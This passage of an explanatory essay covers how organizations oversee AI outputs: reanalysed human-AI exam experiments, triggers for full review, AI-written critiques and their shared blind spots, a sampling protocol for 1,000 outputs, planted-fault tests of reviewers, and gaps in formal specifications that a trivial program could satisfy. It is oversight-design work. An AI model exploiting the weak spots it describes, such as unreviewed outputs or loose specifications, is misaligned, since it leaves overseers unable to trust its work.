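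An earlier experiment had seemed more encouraging. Bowman and colleagues found that people who could question an AI assistant answered 75% of difficult exam questions correctly, while unaided people and the assistant alone both scored 57%, though the assistant reached 66% with better prompting. When Recchia and colleagues reanalyzed the conversations, they found that people sent an average of 4.5 messages before right answers and 5.6 before wrong ones, and did best when they sent none. They suggest that people may have answered the questions they knew and accepted the assistant's answers to the rest.

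Simple arithmetic shows that this strategy could explain the whole gain. Each question had four choices, so someone who knows 43% of the answers and guesses the rest will score about 57%. If that person accepts the assistant's answer instead of guessing, and the assistant is right 57% of the time, the score becomes

0.43 + 0.57 × 0.57 ≈ 0.75

People can reach this score without noticing any of the assistant's mistakes. The message counts don't prove that people used the strategy, because harder questions may have led to longer conversations. If they did use it, its benefit will shrink as AI systems come to know everything their overseers know.

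People in the experiment were also too sure of their answers. When Bowman and colleagues combined the votes on each exam question, the answers that reached the maximum confidence of 99% were right only 81% of the time. Since feeling sure is a poor guide, an organization should decide in advance what will trigger a review of the full work.

### Four triggers for a full examination

| Trigger | What it catches | What it tends to miss | Main cost |
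|---|---|---|---|
| An alarm from the preview | Faults that make the preview look wrong | Faults that leave it looking normal | Examining sound work after false alarms |
| Random choice | Any kind of fault, in proportion to the share examined | Most faults, if the share is small | Examining mostly sound work |
| A link from a claim to its evidence | Claims that the evidence doesn't support | Anything the preview leaves out | Opening and reading each link |
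| An AI-written critique | Many errors in the text | Omissions and errors that AI critics share | Sorting good criticisms from bad ones |

Alarms are efficient because they direct the overseer to the most suspicious work, but they provide no information about the rest. Checking work at random is an inefficient way to find faults, but it doesn't require the overseer to know what kind of fault to look for.

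Links help most when the overseer can check the evidence quickly. In a second task, Bowman and colleagues gave people five minutes to answer a question about a story of roughly 5,000 words, too little time to read it. Participants often asked the assistant for a quotation containing the answer, then searched for it in the story. They got 77% of the questions right, compared with 49% without help and 67% for the assistant alone at its best. The reanalysis found no association between longer conversations and wrong answers in this task.

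A link should open the evidence for a claim, not another AI system's opinion that the claim is true. For "all tests pass", it should open the test output. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) reports fact-checking experiments in which people relied too much on an AI assistant when it showed its verdict, explanation and confidence. Their trust was more appropriate when it showed only search results and evidence.

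Jain and colleagues also combined human and AI ratings according to how confident the AI rater was, which was more accurate than using either alone. An organization could similarly send people the cases in which an AI checker is least confident. This would not catch mistakes the checker makes confidently, so people would still need to check a random sample.

### AI-written critiques

*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI, 2022) tested whether AI-written criticisms help people find flaws in summaries. Writers produced summaries with a deliberate, hard-to-spot flaw. Other people then looked for problems, some of them with eight AI-written criticisms to draw on. They found the intended flaw 27% of the time without the criticisms and 45% of the time with them, so even with help they missed more than half of the flaws. Both groups took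 about the same amount of time. The share of their own criticisms that were valid barely changed, at 71% with help and 73% without.

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) reported that AI critics caught substantially more planted bugs than experienced contractors, who spent about 50 minutes on each review. But the critics also reported bugs that didn't exist. Contractors who started from an AI critique caught about as many real bugs as the critics did alone, and reported fewer invented ones. They often deleted the AI's comments and less often added their own, so they seem to have helped mainly by filtering the AI's comments.

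Current AI critics can find many errors cheaply. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers by altering some passages and deleting others. GPT-5.5 caught 71 for about 30 cents a paper. Refine.ink, a commercial reviewing service that costs around $50 a paper, caught 57, including some that the other systems missed. Together, all the systems caught 93.

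The seven errors that every system missed were omissions. For example, Litvak had removed one paper's statement that its researchers had reported all their measures and exclusions, and no system flagged its absence. If the 11 systems in the main comparison had missed errors independently, the chance that any error would get past all of them would have been under 2%, so they evidently tend to miss the same kinds of errors.

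The systems' detection rates also vary by type of error. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) found that the reviewing tool Reviewer3 caught 35% of planted errors in experiments but only 10% of those in reasoning. Some reviewing tools list only the five to ten highest-priority issues in each paper, so such tests may understate how useful they are.

The 30 cents doesn't include a person's time. GPT-5.5 wrote 512 comments on the ten papers, and Litvak did not check how many of those about other matters were right. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, 2026) had 45 scientists rate 2,960 criticisms of papers from *Nature* and related journals. Each rating took about seven minutes, including time spent on the papers. At that pace, checking the average paper's 51 comments would take about six hours.

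The scientists judged 82% to 86% of the AI systems' criticisms correct, depending on the model. The figure was 92% for the best human reviewer of each paper and 79% for the worst. The AI systems' correct criticisms were more often important than those of the best human reviewer. About a quarter of the AI systems' criticisms raised issues that no human reviewer had mentioned. But two AI reviewers made the same criticism far more often than two human reviewers did (21% of comparisons, against 3%). An organization that already has one AI critique may therefore gain more from a human reviewer than from a second AI system. These models date from 2025, and newer ones may be right more often.

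Scientists who receive AI reviews seem to see similar limits. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports that after a trial at AAAI, a large AI conference, 49% of survey respondents agreed that the AI review had missed points a person would probably have caught, while 14% disagreed. Respondents still preferred the AI reviews to human ones on six of nine measures of quality.

### A protocol for 1,000 outputs

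An organization can review both the outputs an overseer flags and a random sample of the rest. Suppose an AI system produces 1,000 outputs, of which 20 are faulty. An overseer with a d′ of 1 judges a preview of each, using the neutral threshold, and flags about 316. Reviewers then examine in full every flagged output and a random 5% of the others, and catch 90% of the faults in the outputs they examine. The table shows the average result.

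| | Outputs | Faults among them | Faults caught | Faults remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged and examined | 316 | 13.8 | 12.4 | 1.4 |
| Passed, then examined at random | 34 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| Passed and never examined | 650 | 5.9 | 0 | 5.9 |
| Total | 1,000 | 20 | 12.7 | 7.3 |

About seven faults remain after 350 full examinations, most of them in outputs that nobody opened. About 14 would remain if the 350 outputs were chosen at random, and two would remain if all 1,000 were examined.

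Reviewers find one fault per 25 flagged outputs they examine, compared with about one per 120 randomly chosen outputs. If they wanted only to catch more faults, they would do better to replace the random outputs with the 34 that came closest to being flagged, which would contain about twice as many faults.

Examining a random share of the full works helps measure how many faults don't show in the previews. Without this check, the organization would know that it had caught 12 faults, but not whether the overseer had missed another 6 or 60.

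One batch gives only a rough estimate of the fault rate among passed outputs. Since 0.9% of the passed outputs are faulty, reviewers will find no faults in the random sample of 34 about three times out of four. A clean sample of that size is still consistent with a fault rate of up to 8% (the 95% upper bound), or nearly 60 faults among the 684 passed outputs. If the reviewers find one fault, the obvious estimate is 1 in 34, or 20 faults among the passed outputs, which is more than three times the true number.

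The estimate becomes more precise as batches accumulate. After 20 batches, reviewers will have examined about 680 passed outputs and found five or six faults. Six faults would give a 95% interval of about 0.3% to 1.9%. But combining batches works only if the AI system and its tasks stay much the same, and the organization may have replaced the model by then. The estimate also leaves out faults that reviewers miss during a full examination.

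The right number of examinations depends on how much harm a missed fault does. If a missed fault costs the organization less than 25 examinations would, reviewers should open only the most suspicious flagged outputs. If it costs more than about 120 examinations, they should open every output. A clumsy sentence in an internal note probably costs less than 25 examinations, while a billing error that affects thousands of customers probably costs more than 120.

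A better preview would help more than extra reading. If the overseer had a d′ of 2.5, the same rules would require only about 165 full examinations and leave about four faults. An organization might achieve some of this improvement by adding an AI critique or links to evidence, but it would have to measure how much they helped.

### Testing reviewers with planted faults

The assumption that full examination catches 90% of faults also needs a test. Reviewers can't tell how many faults they have missed in ordinary work, so an organization can plant known faults in work that seems sound, mix it with other work and count how many of the planted faults the reviewers catch. The test should also include unaltered work to measure false alarms. The organization has to keep a list of the planted faults and remove them before anyone uses the work.

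Planted faults are informative only if they are hard enough to find. Litvak discarded an early set because the AI systems found the errors too easily, and made harder ones partly by deleting text. McAleese and colleagues paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code and describe each as if they had caught it in a review. The contractors also had to check that an AI critic missed each bug in at least one of three attempts.

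It also matters why a reviewer rejects faulty work. In *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research* (2026), researchers planted 65 defects in scientific code and prepared 69 comparison changes without planted defects. They planted some defects twice, once with a test that exposed the error and once with a test that missed it. The system's checks stopped 64 of the 65. One reviewer in the system rejected 46 of them and gave the planted defect as the reason in 44 cases. Rejections of the comparison changes were harder to interpret, because most of the objections were to real weaknesses that nobody had planted.

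A test with only a few planted defects gives an imprecise estimate of a reviewer's catch rate. In *From Verification Failures to Reusable Guidance for Coding Agents* (2026), an automated audit found 10 of 12 planted defects, so the 95% interval for its catch rate was 55% to 95%. The two misses happened because the AI service was over capacity. Once those audits were completed, the result was 12 out of 12, but the interval still started at 76%. If a reviewer catches 90 of 100 planted defects, the interval is 83% to 94%.

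Planted faults can also test previews. If an overseer sees previews of 100 faulty outputs and flags 69, the hit rate is probably between 59% and 77%. The random share in the protocol would take months to give an estimate this precise. But planted faults may not resemble real ones. McAleese and colleagues found that planted bugs were more severe, and harder for people to spot, than bugs that raters had already caught in a model's code. Litvak spread the errors evenly across categories, although nobody knows how common each kind is in published papers. So an organization still needs the random share to find out how often real faults get through.

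### When a computer has checked the proof

For some work, an overseer can safely read only a small part. One example is a proof checked by a proof assistant, a program that checks every step of a proof written in a formal language. If the program accepts the proof, the conclusion follows from the definitions and assumptions, however long the proof is and whoever wrote it. Fermat's Last Theorem takes one line to state, but its proof fills more than a hundred pages. A reader who trusts the proof assistant can skip those pages if it has accepted a formal version of the proof. The reader still has to judge whether the formal statement and its definitions mean what the theorem is supposed to mean, and whether the proof relies on extra assumptions, which the proof assistant can list.

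The same method works for software. A person writes a specification, which is a formal statement of what a program should do, and an AI system writes the program and a proof that it meets the specification. The remaining risk is that the specification doesn't match what the person intended. For example, a specification for a sorting program might require only that the output be in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list would meet that requirement, because an empty list has nothing out of order. The specification must also require that the output contain the same items as the input.

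*From Verification Failures to Reusable Guidance for Coding Agents* shows that such a judgment can require little reading. Each of its 12 programming tasks came in a sound version and a version with a planted gap, which the researchers confirmed with counterexamples or deliberately wrong code. A human reviewer needed about five minutes to go through each pair. The reviewer already knew which version was supposed to be faulty, so the timing doesn't show how accurately people can make the judgment.

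Most work has no such check because nobody can state its goal precisely enough. For example, the requirement "refunds work as before" depends on how the old billing software behaved, and nobody may have written that down in full. It also depends on a payment provider whose systems the programmer can't inspect. It is even harder to write a formal test for whether a summary leaves out something important or whether a research question is worth asking.

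The programmer could still ask for proofs of narrower claims, for example that no refund exceeds the original charge and that the software never pays the same refund twice. A program that refused every refund would satisfy both, so the programmer would also have to think to require that valid refunds go through.
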